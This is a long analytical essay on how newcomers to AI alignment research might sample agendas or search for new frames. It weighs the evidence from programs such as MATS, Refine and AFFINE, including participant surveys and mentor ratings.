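A recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks comparing agendas before starting to learn the basics of one. Nanda replied that he was a big fan of exploring, but that trying some of the basics was one of the best ways to explore. Many people who are completely new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project to apply to his stream. He expects this to teach them much more about whether they want to do such work than reading and thinking would. He added that trying things is less helpful for people who mainly want to think about theories of change, and that knowing the key recent papers in each subfield is valuable.

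So newcomers need different samples for different questions.

| Way of sampling | What it can show | What it mostly can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading recent papers and their critics | The agenda's assumptions and theory of change | Whether the reader would enjoy the work or do it well |
| Talks and conversations | Current doubts and plans that haven't reached the papers | What the daily work is like |
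| A project of one to five days | Whether the basic tasks are enjoyable, and which skills are missing | How the person copes when a longer project goes wrong |
| A two-week sprint | How the person responds to a first setback | Whether they could choose good problems in this area |
| Several weeks under a second mentor | How another expert would judge the same ideas | Whether either mentor's agenda will succeed |

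Talks take little time, but participants don't always go to them. MATS held 23 seminars in Summer 2023 and decided that the breadth they offered wasn't worth the low attendance, so it planned 12 to 16 for the following cohort. People seem to learn more about fit from projects. Jay Bailey took part in the training phase of Nanda's stream in Winter 2022-23 but did not get a place in the main program. He said afterwards that the training had helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue interpretability in the long term, and he counted this as a benefit even though he hadn't produced a paper.

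A second mentor is the hardest kind of sample to arrange but could teach a participant the most about their first mentor. Lena's mentor waited until week five to ask whether another AI model could catch the lies by reading the conversation. Researchers in AI control often use one model to monitor another, so a mentor from that field might have asked on the first day. Lena would have learned more about her project and seen that her first mentor tends to look inside models first.

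A newcomer can read papers or do a weekend project before applying to any program, but regular attention from two experienced researchers is much harder to get outside one. Participants who use program time to sample agendas therefore have good reason to spend it working with a second mentor, and to do the reading and small projects beforehand.

### Misleading samples and endless comparison

People may draw the wrong conclusions from short trials. If Lena had tried probes for only a day, she would have left with a probe that did no better than chance, without knowing that her code was at fault. After two weeks she had reproduced someone else's result, but the difficult part of the project was still ahead. Nanda's team, made up of experienced researchers who already know the methods, recommends a fixed limit on open-ended exploration and aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive.

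Short trials also favor some agendas over others. In interpretability a beginner can produce a graph in an afternoon, while a weekend on agent foundations may leave them with a page of failed definitions. Professionals may also prefer work that shows quick results. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports that about 125 alignment researchers, probably surveyed in early 2024, were most excited about interpretability and evaluations of AI models, and least excited about theoretical work. Yet they generally did not think that alignment research was on track to succeed. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop suspect that people prefer the popular areas because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. The survey didn't test this explanation, and all three have an interest in it because they work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected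 approaches. But if they are right, newcomers who sample through short projects will tend to choose the agendas that are already popular.

Newcomers can also mistake what they already know for what they would be good at. Lena writes decent Python and has never tried to formalize a concept like agency, so she would probably do better in her first week of AI control than in one of agent foundations. Those early results would be better evidence of where she can contribute soonest than of how good she would be after a year.

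Sampling can still be useful if people adapt it to the agenda. For agent foundations, Lena could spend several days working through one published argument, try to extend it, and then ask a researcher in the field to criticize her attempt. For any agenda, she could ask someone who has worked on it for a year what a typical bad month was like. She should trust a trial more as evidence that she dislikes the daily work than as evidence that the agenda is unsound.

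Comparing agendas can also become a way to avoid starting. Nanda told the graduate that people trying to enter the field often spend all their time looking for the optimal thing to do and forget that they have to do something. The graduate recognized the habit. They would read an article that recommended one direction, doubt their plan, and then find another article that changed their mind again. They learned less than they would have by trying something.

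This danger is probably greater before a program than during it, because once the program starts, participants have a stream to fall back on and a research plan to submit. Lena could also set her own limits by treating lie detection as her default, writing down what she would have to find in AI control to switch, and choosing a date for deciding. If she hadn't found it by then, she would go back to her probe.

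## The case for searching outside existing agendas

Suppose Lena compares lie detection with AI control and picks the better agenda. Supporters of frame-finding would still object that other people defined both agendas. If nobody has yet stated the alignment problem well, she may only have chosen between badly posed questions.

Lena's project is open to this kind of doubt because her probe is useful only if a dangerous AI system would have something like beliefs and would contradict them. A frame-finder might ask whether a far more capable system would have such beliefs, or whether it could mislead people with true statements alone. Lena could finish her project, and then another one in AI control, without having to consider these questions.

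### Why short programs favor familiar questions

AFFINE, a group that ran a month-long alignment seminar in spring 2026, calls the field of alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks an agreed framework. Its organizers think researchers don't have good enough concepts of mind, values and purpose to state the core problems. Researchers do make progress on related problems, such as controlling AI systems of weak or moderate strength, because they can describe these in the language of other sciences.

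Most training programs expect finished work within months. AFFINE believes that, because the field is unsettled, participants can reliably produce it only by accepting an existing frame too early. Anthropic, for example, advertises that over 65% of the more than 200 people in its fellowship since early 2025 have published work from it. A fellow who spent the whole program confused about what values are would probably lower that figure, though the figure doesn't prove that the fellows avoided harder questions.

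Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher, made a related complaint about MATS in a comment on AFFINE's funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). He wrote that the MATS graduates he talks to often seem not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. This is one person's impression. In 2023 MATS did require participants to set out a threat model in their research plans, but someone can write a decent paragraph about a threat model in an afternoon and never return to it.

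Jobs and grants can reinforce the pattern. One critic of MATS's work on hiring needs imagined a field with 10,000 people in interpretability and ten in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, money and ready-made project ideas would be in interpretability, and most researchers would call it the most promising direction, but none of that would be good evidence that they were right.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment for about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* that mainstream research suffers from the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. Another commenter expected the most useful research to come from people who try something extremely simple, get an unexpected result and follow it up. The commenter added that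 researchers can sometimes find a way to test a question nobody has tested before. Benson-Tilsen liked the idea but doubted that there were enough such questions.

Lena's own surprise in week five changed her research question, but she went on assuming that lies were the right thing to look for.

### How someone searches for a frame

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt) suggests an exercise called Builder/Breaker, in which a researcher proposes a design for a safe and useful AI, then tries to find the fundamental reason it can't work. Benson-Tilsen tells beginners to break about five proposals, come up with one or two of their own, and break those too. He advises them to work mostly on complete designs, because someone who works on a single component can hide the hard part in another.

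After each failure, the researcher tries to draw a broad lesson, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then looks for counterexamples to it. This gives some feedback without an experiment, but the quality of that feedback is limited by the researcher's own reasoning.

Benson-Tilsen also warns about shallow doubt. Newcomers often ask "alignment to what?" because it is the easiest assumption to question, and so avoid learning what experienced researchers are trying to tell them. He wants people to study others' conclusions while deferring to them as little as possible. He adds that this work attracts less funding, mentorship and collaboration, and that people who don't want to accept those disadvantages should feel free to do something else.

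### Refine's search for new agendas

Adam Shimi ran the Refine program at Conjecture, an AI company in London, from August to October 2022. He wanted it to produce conceptual alignment researchers with their own radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that three obstacles made this difficult. Newcomers who learned from established researchers adopted those researchers' picture of the problem. Many people wrongly believed they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Those who started alone got almost no feedback.

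Refine paid its five participants a stipend. Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for people with access to unusual ideas, and only then for people who understood alignment. Four participants came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

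The plan was to spend the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. In the ten weeks after that, participants would repeat the same cycle:

1. The participant came up with an idea and explored it.
2. Shimi and the participant discussed what the idea assumed, what was useful in it and where it failed.
3. If they saw no good way to take it further, the participant wrote it up and started on something else.
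4. If questioning the idea had opened up new directions, the participant explored those.

Shimi acted as a generalist mentor who commented on every participant's ideas and had no agenda for participants to join. *Refine’s Third Blog Post Day/Week* reports that partway through the program, they were still mainly generating ideas and paying less attention to making them easy for others to follow. Regular blog post days pushed participants to get outside feedback, and the organizers left most of the work on clarity for October.

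In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published soon after the program ended, Shimi scored Refine 0 out of 5 on its original goal. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (creating programs and institutions for other researchers), and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly.

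Participants also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and several established researchers said the participants understood the problem deeply by the end of the program. Shimi noted that some participants had worked in alignment before and that other researchers gave negative feedback.

### Why Refine missed its goal

Shimi blamed a "lack of optimization" at each stage. He had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities that already supplied many alignment researchers, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also decided that independent conceptual researchers need four traits: wanting to start right away, coping with the emotional and financial strain, generating their own ideas, and learning from mistakes. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of them.

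After running a program designed to keep newcomers free of existing agendas, Shimi concluded that they needed to survey those agendas first. He thought the training should have started with a broad tour of the state of the art, along with explicit exercises and an early effort to poke holes in models of alignment. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, recommends reading a few of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on alignment and not much more. If Shimi is right, sampling agendas is useful preparation for finding a frame, although someone sampling for this purpose would focus more on the assumptions the agendas share than on which one to join.

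Shimi came to doubt the goal as well. He thought that by trying to produce people who might have new ideas, he was leaving the next generation the hardest question, which was what it would take to solve alignment. He had his own plan for working on that question with his team at Conjecture, so he stopped running Refine. He also thought that MATS and PIBBSS, a program that brings in researchers from other disciplines, had since filled much of the gap.

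In a 2024 discussion, one commenter who had talked to Shimi about Refine considered it more of a success than he did. The commenter expected very few genuinely new directions even from a perfectly run program, and thought the most common kind of success would be variations on existing approaches. Another commenter proposed asking established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. Both thought three months was clearly too short.

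The small cohort size supports this milder view. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time. With a 20% chance each, it would produce none about a third of the time. Refine's result is strong evidence only against success rates of around 45% or more, which few people would have expected. Funders have a reason to doubt that a program like Refine will reliably produce new agendas, but they can't infer from its result whether one participant in ten would succeed or none.

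### A month without expected results

AFFINE avoided one of Refine's problems by not asking for new agendas. The organizers said in their call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, that participants would spend the month learning, explaining and debating ideas rather than trying to produce novel research. Thirty participants met at a chateau in the Czech countryside from April 28 to May 28, 2026. Most had a background in science, technology or mathematics, and their knowledge of alignment varied widely.

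The seminar's mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice, but participants weren't each assigned a mentor. The organizers think good mentors are scarce, and that a single guide discourages the independence a frame-finder needs. They built an app where participants could list topics they were willing to explain. Someone might learn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it, and teach it to another participant the next day. AFFINE believes teaching forces people to rework their understanding of a subject, and says participants gained most of their expertise from each other.

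This model brings back the worry that beginners will teach each other naive ideas. AFFINE had far more experienced people around than a reading group would, including Abram Demski, Richard Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy, though some gave only talks or temporary help. But a beginner can find a wrong explanation convincing, and the retrospective does not report any check on what participants taught each other.

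The organizers had trouble convincing participants that nobody would judge them on output. People tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted and produce it. According to one participant, the organizers held a mandatory session halfway through to tell everyone to stop, because people were focusing far too much on visible results. The organizers eventually found it worked best to tell participants directly that they were there for ambitious theory and should try only to look in the right kind of direction.

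Participants had some reason to be suspicious, because AFFINE had said in its call for applications that, if funding allowed, it would choose about ten of the most promising people for a year-long fellowship. It promised to reward collaboration, partly to reduce rivalry, but participants still had a reason to impress the organizers. MATS has the same problem with its extensions. A program might reduce the pressure to impress by choosing people for longer funding before they arrive, but it would then know much less about them.

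Some experienced researchers doubted that the seminar would teach the right skill. Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, objected to the funding proposal because it lacked a model of how people learn to make progress when there is no obvious next step. He had found that students avoided the hard problem by studying linear algebra or reading other people's work. Mateusz Bagiński, the seminar's main organizer, replied that learning existing ideas first helps people avoid approaches that predictably fail. He planned to teach research skills too, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them.

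Ngo liked the project but worried about its selection criteria. He thought asking for good team players could exclude some of the most interesting scientists, and that people motivated mainly by saving the world may be worse at open-ended theory. He also wanted participants to leave with a sense of why alignment is interesting, because dwelling on its difficulty doesn't help people think of promising directions. Mayer and Ngo both went on to serve as mentors.

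### What the ratings can show

One month after the AFFINE seminar, participants rated it on a scale from one to ten. The average ratings were 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity, and 8.1 for its long-term effect on their mental state. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. The organizers warn against taking such numbers too seriously.

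The ratings are decent evidence that participants enjoyed the month and believed it had changed their thinking. A month is long enough to learn whether people have stayed in touch or followed through on their plans, and AFFINE says they carried out most of them. But nobody can observe a long-term effect on productivity after a month, so the rating of that effect is a forecast.

Participants' ratings also can't show whether their new models of alignment were more accurate, because a persuasive but mistaken theory could change someone's thinking just as much as a correct one. None of Refine's five participants had met the program's goal, yet all five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

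A better test would compare AFFINE participants with similar applicants who did not get a place. A year later, researchers could read each person's work without knowing which group the person was in, and judge whether it raised a new and important question. A year might still be too soon. Benson-Tilsen recommended funding the seminar and the fellowship together because he thought people probably need several years to learn to approach the core problem, with only occasional feedback.

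AFFINE reports that participants who worked in governance or public communication, and did not want to be researchers, found the seminar much more useful than events designed for them. It also quotes Haru Kim, a participant who valued having time to examine basic assumptions without pressure for immediate output. A month-long seminar like this may therefore be worth attending even for people who never find a new frame.

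For the next seminar, AFFINE wants a clearer mission, an opening curriculum on the hard problems, fewer scheduled activities and a regular mentor to give each participant open-ended guidance. The last change would bring it a little closer to the mentor model it set out to avoid. In a later funding request, AFFINE said it had scheduled the seminar for January and was talking to the organizers of PIBBSS about collaborating. Manifund, the funding platform that hosted the request, lists a $10,000 donation for the preparations. AFFINE also wants to start a longer fellowship. It had earlier budgeted about $1.6 million for a full year, compared with about $180,000 for the seminar alone.

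### How many approaches the field needs

Sending newcomers to look for new frames makes most sense if the field needs many more approaches. In 2022, Shimi thought it needed far more, because none of the existing ones seemed to offer a full solution. He also argued from the history of science that important discoveries often combine evidence from many ways of looking at a problem. On this view, an approach that fails can still contribute something that others build on.

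Roman Leventov disagreed in a discussion under *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. He thought that short timelines and limited resources meant the field should develop only about five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer. He expected developers to apply several at once, each covering part of the complexity of human values, and thought that more than three or four scientifically sound approaches would cover nearly all of it. He therefore thought the exact choice of approaches mattered little, and that most effort should go into those that already had momentum and that AI companies were more likely to adopt. He still wanted a lot of originality in other areas, such as information security and governance after the arrival of advanced AI.

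Ryan Kidd of MATS took a middle position. He thought there was some chance that alignment would require radically new paradigms, but said MATS did not try to maximize originality. He saw its portfolio of agendas as a hedge.

The disagreement depends more on whether all the approaches miss the same thing than on how many there are. Suppose each approach independently covers a random half of what matters. Four approaches would then cover about 94% of it and seven more than 99%, so Leventov would be right that a few are enough. But if every existing approach misses the same fifth of the problem, adding more of the same kind cannot bring coverage above 80%. Finding an approach that covers the missing fifth would then be worth more than improving all the others.

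Leventov denied that there was a glaring hole of this kind, while AFFINE's organizers believe there is one. Neither can measure it, because that would require an accepted statement of the whole problem. Kidd's middle position is sensible given that uncertainty, since a field that puts a small share of its people into frame-finding loses little if Leventov is right. But Lena might not be the right person to do that work.

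### Whether AI makes new frames more valuable

AFFINE also bases its case for frame-finding on what AI systems do well. They have become very good at research problems with a precise statement and a reliable way to check the answer, as in coding and technical mathematics. Developers can easily reward success on such problems, so AFFINE expects AI to keep improving faster at research within a frame than at finding a new one. It also expects people to hand much of the work on aligning superintelligence to weaker AI systems. Progress would then depend on humans who can find the right questions and recognize bad answers.

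AFFINE's evidence from 2026 mostly concerns work within a frame. Its organizers found Anthropic's Fable model much better at technical mathematics than the earlier Opus 4.8. Demski said Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for him, because he now felt he could keep making progress with it. These impressions support the claim that AI is improving quickly, but they don't show whether it is improving faster at working within a frame than at finding new ones. Demski is a theorist who works on open-ended questions, so his experience could equally mean that AI is becoming useful for finding new frames.

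Organizations that Teichman interviewed for MATS expect Connectors to become more valuable, which offers some support for searching outside existing agendas. They also expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Teichman said that MATS had not expressly assessed how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, but that AI companies now want something closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extreme research taste. This preference makes the forecast a weaker reason to train as a pure frame-finder.

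Teichman's interviewees also said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. AFFINE similarly says that people struggle to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. But this is also an argument for depth, because Lena would need to know how probes go wrong to judge an AI-written interpretability paper, and she learns that by spending twelve weeks working on a probe.

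Leventov reached a different conclusion from a similar premise in 2023. He wrote that if AI companies were going to have AI do most of the science, programs should train fewer people to generate research and more to find weaknesses in it. Kidd thought the distinction was less clear, since two AI systems that generate research might also criticize each other's proposals. Builder/Breaker trains both skills, so a newcomer could benefit from it whichever skill turns out to be scarcer.

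The boundary between well-specified and open-ended research is also blurry. A mathematician may have to invent a new concept to answer someone else's precisely stated question, so an AI system that solves hard, well-specified problems may already be learning part of what frame-finding requires. A more direct test would be to give AI systems and human researchers the same vague worry about advanced AI, ask each to turn it into a research question, and have experts judge the questions without knowing who wrote them.

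Timing is another problem for AFFINE's argument. If Benson-Tilsen is right that people need several years to learn this kind of work, a newcomer who starts in January 2027 has to bet that AI will still be worse at it than they are around 2030. Someone who spends a month on Builder/Breaker before joining a stream takes a much smaller risk, and can use the practice to question the assumptions behind a mentor's agenda.

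## What training programs have tried and what they measured

If a program could provide both breadth and depth with little extra effort, newcomers would not have to choose between them. MATS has tried reading courses, discussion groups, mixed housing and teams of people with different skills, and it has surveyed participants about what they gained. Participants who spent nearly all their time on one project still said they understood the wider field better by the end. But the surveys have no comparison group, so they can't show whether those people would have gained more from a few weeks of sampling.

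### The pilot and the teams of three

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) described the first version of MATS, a six-week trial, in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021). SERI defined the program's broad subject, "alignment theory", as reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments, but the assignments were much narrower. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, mentored everyone. For the final phase, he picked a set of existing research posts, and each participant chose one to explain more clearly and extend. This taught participants one argument well but limited their choice to posts that Hubinger had selected.

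In the summer of 2022, John Wentworth tried to get breadth from a team instead of from each person. He put his MATS participants in groups of three: a theorist who turned vague ideas into mathematics, an experimentalist who ran the tests, and a "distillitator" who drew ideas out of the other two and wrote up the results. Wentworth explained in *MATS Models* (2022) that experiments provide information about the world and theory helps people decide where to look, but that few people are good at both and even fewer can also write well. He chose groups of three because he thinks that in larger groups somebody usually ends up watching.

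Each person had to make sure their part got done, but Wentworth encouraged everyone to do some of everything so that they understood each other's work. In such a team, Lena could have run experiments on most days and spent some afternoons on proofs. She would have gained a wider range of skills but seen only one mentor's agenda.

In one of Wentworth's workshops, about 15 participants wrote out a "game tree" of alignment, which listed strategies, the ways each could fail, patches for those failures, and the ways the patches could fail. He hoped newcomers would notice which bottlenecks kept turning up and avoid spending years on less valuable problems. As evidence that this could work, he said that he and two other researchers had reached essentially the same subproblem by very different routes. But Wentworth was leading the workshop, so participants might reach that subproblem because of his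 influence. Many participants also complained that the document was unmanageable.

People told Wentworth that the workshops were valuable, but he didn't know whether the skills lasted. He had three weeks for training but thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with his own range of skills.

### Teaching breadth alongside a project

In Summer 2023, MATS gave participants broad training in alignment before their main research began. They spent June in a remote training phase that included Alignment 201, a course with four discussion sessions. About a quarter attended no sessions, and about 15% attended all four. Rocket and colleagues think this was because many mentors set their own reading, and some told participants to give the course a lower priority.

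Participants who took the course rated it 6.8 out of 10 on average. Its net promoter score (the percentage of people answering nine or ten minus the percentage answering six or less) was −18, compared with +69 for the research phase that followed. One participant wanted more advanced discussions, another wanted a slower pace, and one had trouble fitting the course around their mentor's demands.

The following winter, MATS replaced the course with seven weekly strategy discussions during the research phase, on questions such as how hard alignment is and how to prioritize safety research. Participants were enrolled by default but could opt out, and the median participant attended four. According to Rocket and colleagues, 51% would have preferred fewer discussions and another 5.7% would have preferred many fewer. One participant said each discussion took about half a day including the reading,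 which became much harder to spare as deadlines approached. MATS decided to hold more of the discussions early in the next program and to let people opt in.

It is hard to tell how much breadth either format produced. In both cohorts, participants rated their understanding of the major alignment organizations' agendas at the start and end of the research phase. The summer participants had just finished Alignment 201 when they gave their first rating, so their average gain of 1.75 points on a ten-point scale doesn't measure the course's effect. The winter participants had the strategy discussions between their two ratings and gained 1.93 points, only 0.18 more, in a research phase that was two weeks longer. The winter cohort also had about half as many seminars, which may have reduced its gain. Still, participants probably picked up most of their breadth outside the organized discussions.

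Much of the value of MATS may have come from other participants. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, 82% considered their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One alumnus described getting a better picture of the field as an "osmosis process" that was hard to credit to specific people. In the winter survey, 38% of participants named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and about 31% named their peers.

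Mixing streams in housing and discussion groups may have helped, and it took little research time. Some participants in Summer 2023 also collaborated on projects across streams.

The advice from MATS to "download but don't defer" takes even less time, but the program's published surveys give little evidence of whether participants followed it. A program could check by asking participants and mentors, at the start and at the end, to rate how promising several agendas are. If participants' ratings moved toward their own mentor's on every agenda, including ones the mentor knew little about, the participants would probably be deferring.

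Among Summer 2023 participants, those who credited more of the program's value to their mentor were more likely to say that their publication record had stopped being an obstacle, while those who credited less of it to their mentor were more likely to report getting better at developing a theory of change. Mentors may mainly help people finish research, while peers and support staff help them think about why it matters. But this is a correlation among at most 60 people, and participants with a clear theory of change may have needed less from a mentor.

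When participants didn't have time for both these activities and their projects, they usually worked on their projects. Some mentors in Summer 2023 also encouraged participants to put their research ahead of the written research plan. Participants lost the most points on the plan's sections about threat models and theories of change. A program that wants people to compare agendas probably has to set aside time for that before they have a project.

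### How Neel Nanda's exploration phase works

Nanda's stream sets aside this time before the main program. The Summer 2026 round had four stages:

1. **Work task.** Applicants spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their own choice and submit a write-up of what they learned.
2. **Preparation.** About 32 of them enter a five-week online exploration phase. They spend the first three weeks reading papers, attending talks and doing small projects together.
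3. **Sprint.** They spend the last two weeks on a research project in pairs.
4. **Research phase.** Nanda keeps about eight people, largely on the strength of their sprint projects, for the twelve-week program in person.

According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, the exploration phase ended on March 6 and the research phase began on June 1, so participants explored for five weeks without losing any of the twelve research weeks. By then they had also spent two weeks on research in the area with a partner, which gave them more evidence about their fit than most people have when they start a MATS project.

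In the Winter 2023-24 round, exploration led directly into research projects. Nanda accepted 30 people, who watched him do research live, discussed whether interpretability was useful at all, and programmed in pairs. He kept ten, and the pairs he kept continued their sprint projects in the research phase.

This design has two limitations as a model for sampling. The first is that participants explore only interpretability. They can find out which of its problems and methods suit them, and a discussion of whether the whole approach is useful may raise doubts about it. But they don't learn what a week of AI control or agent foundations is like. Some later move to other agendas. Nanda says that in an earlier round, five people he did not keep found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part.

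The second is that the exploration phase is also a competition. In Winter 2023-24, 14 people audited it, knowing they could not win a place in the research phase. They were allowed to do the sprint, but as far as MATS knows, none completed it. They may have been busy or only wanted the lectures, but this suggests that the prospect of a place helps get people through the most demanding two weeks. Participants competing for one of eight places also have a reason to choose a safe project over an informative one.

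The competition also makes it hard to tell what exploring taught the people who later did well. Nanda picks about 32 people by their work on a research task, then about eight of them by their work on a longer task. Those eight would probably outperform most newcomers even if they had learned nothing in between.

The unsigned analysis of MATS's application data has the same problem. One of its pages, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, follows 23 of Nanda's trainees who were in the general applicant pool for Summer 2026. At least one stream ranked 13 of them (57%), compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants who reached the final stage. The trainees and the other finalists had about the same average score in the general application review, so at first sight the exploration phase seems to have made a large difference.

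But the stream that ranked them may have been Nanda's own. If eight of the 13 were the people he kept, other mentors would have ranked five of the remaining 15, or 33%. With so few people, the true rate could range from about 15% to 58%, so Nanda's trainees may have done no better with other mentors than anyone else. Even a clear advantage could have come from his selection rather than his training.

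### What participants reported

The retrospectives by Rocket and colleagues are the most detailed account of what participants thought they gained. They cover 60 participants in Summer 2023 and 63 in Winter 2023-24, when the program was much smaller than it is now.

| Measure | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average gain of 1.75 points out of 10 | Average gain of 1.93 points out of 10 |
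| Depth (technical skill) | Improvement rated 7.2 out of 10 at the end | Average gain of 1.53 points out of 10 |
| Taste (adjusting research direction independently) | Improvement rated about 7 out of 10 at the end | Average gain of 1.35 points out of 10 |
| Theory of change | Improvement rated 5.9 out of 10 at the end | Average gain of 1.25 points out of 10 |
| Value credited to mentors | 61% credited them with at least half the program's value | 38% called mentorship the most valuable part |
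| Choice of project | About a quarter had total control; about a quarter were assigned a project or picked from a list | Most commonly, the mentor shaped the project |
| Publication record an obstacle at the end | 75%, up from the start | Over 60%, down from the start |
| Topics | A third of projects on evaluations and demonstrations; a fifth on mechanistic interpretability | 52% of talks on interpretability, including 37% on mechanistic interpretability |

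The two columns are directly comparable only for breadth. At the end of the summer program, MATS asked participants to rate how much they had improved in depth and taste. In the winter, it asked participants for their level of skill before and after the program and took the difference. A summer rating of 7.2 for improvement in depth could therefore reflect a smaller gain than the winter's 1.53 points.

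The winter figures give some support to early specialization. Participants worked mainly on one project, yet they reported at least as much improvement in breadth as in depth. Supporters could argue that participants gain breadth as a by-product of the program, so they don't need to give up research weeks for it.

But a point of breadth isn't equivalent to a point of depth. On the depth scale, five meant an average researcher in the area and ten meant world class. On the breadth scale, ten meant that researchers at any major organization would consider the participant fluent in its agenda. Participants may also have started lower on breadth, where a few good conversations can raise a rating quickly. Participants who can describe six agendas also may not know which one to work on.

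Taste improved less than breadth or depth in the winter cohort, which fits the view that taste takes longer to learn. But the differences are small, and ten weeks may be too short for people to tell whether their judgment has improved. Someone who has just learned how often research ideas fail might reasonably rate their own judgment lower than before.

### Pivoting and publishing

The publication figures come closest to a comparison between pivoting and committing. The number of participants who saw their publication record as an obstacle rose over the Summer 2023 program and fell in the next cohort, that winter. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter participants concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work", and say this matches their impression.

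If they are right, pivoting hurts people who need a paper. But the two cohorts also differed in other ways. The winter research phase lasted ten weeks instead of eight, MATS had introduced programming tests for some applicants, and many more participants worked on interpretability, where a newcomer can produce results quickly. Participants also reported how they felt about their publication record rather than how many papers they had, and spending two months around people with publications can be enough to make someone worry more about their own.

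The setback from changing direction could also be temporary. A participant who changes direction three times and finishes nothing by September may choose a better project for the extension. To find out, MATS would need to record how often each participant changed direction and compare their work a year or two later.

The topic figures show how much a participant's agenda depends on who is mentoring. The share of work on mechanistic interpretability rose from about a fifth to 37% between consecutive cohorts. Newcomers' interests probably didn't change that much in half a year, but 16 of the 23 winter mentors were new. MATS thought 37% was too high and planned to have more participants work on evaluations, oversight and AI control. For Winter 2024-25, MATS used advisors' ratings to help choose mentors and decide how many participants each would get.

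So when Lena chooses interpretability, the people who decided how many places to give it have partly made the choice for her. That isn't necessarily bad, since MATS's advisors know far more about the agendas than she does. But she can't infer much from a topic's popularity among MATS participants about whether newcomers who had looked at several agendas would prefer it.

### What mentors' ratings add

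Mentors also rate participants, which avoids relying on participants' judgment of their own progress. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, an unsigned analysis, examines these ratings for four cohorts of 76 to 106 people each. Mentors gave separate scores for skill in the research area, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its goals. In each cohort, a single overall factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. If the scores had been unrelated, it would have accounted for about 25%.

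The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor's good general impression of someone raises all their scores. The pattern doesn't prove a halo effect, because people who do good research may also know more about the field. But it does make the ratings a poor way to compare breadth and depth. If two weeks of sampling made participants broader and slightly less skilled in their own area, mentors might rate them about the same as before.

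Another page, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, reports that the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The rest comes partly from mentors' different standards, unforeseeable problems with projects, and errors in the ratings. Some of it probably also comes from the fit between a participant and a project, which nobody can judge from an application. Supporters of sampling could argue that fit accounts for much of the rest, but the figures are also compatible with fit hardly mattering.

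Comparing cohorts doesn't help much either. According to *MATS fellow selection*, mentors' average ratings of participants stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even though MATS partly centralized its review of applications for the last one. The participants may have been about equally good each time, or mentors may have compared them with others in the same cohort, in which case the average would barely change even if a new design made everyone better. If MATS added a sampling phase for everyone next year and the average was 7.4, it would learn very little about whether the phase had helped.

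### Where participants go afterwards

Alumni surveys measure results that matter more than a rating on the last day. Seventy-two alumni of MATS's first four programs answered its 2024 survey, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on alignment through a job, an internship or independent work, and 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum.

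One alumnus thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job. Another would have preferred to attend in 2024 rather than 2023, because they had since learned more machine learning at ARENA, a technical training program. The second account is a reason to build basic skills before taking a place with a mentor, whichever schedule the program follows.

*Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned analysis, covers a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, of what 106 alumni think MATS did for their careers. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Designers of a sampling phase should therefore consider its effect on references. A mentor who has worked with someone for ten weeks can say less about them than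 one who has worked with them for twelve, although a participant who samples a second stream might have two people to ask.

The survey's employment figures are harder to use. For the newest group, the analysis reports 94% at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier AI companies, so these can't be separate categories of current jobs. The respondents also chose to take part and, according to the analysis, were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

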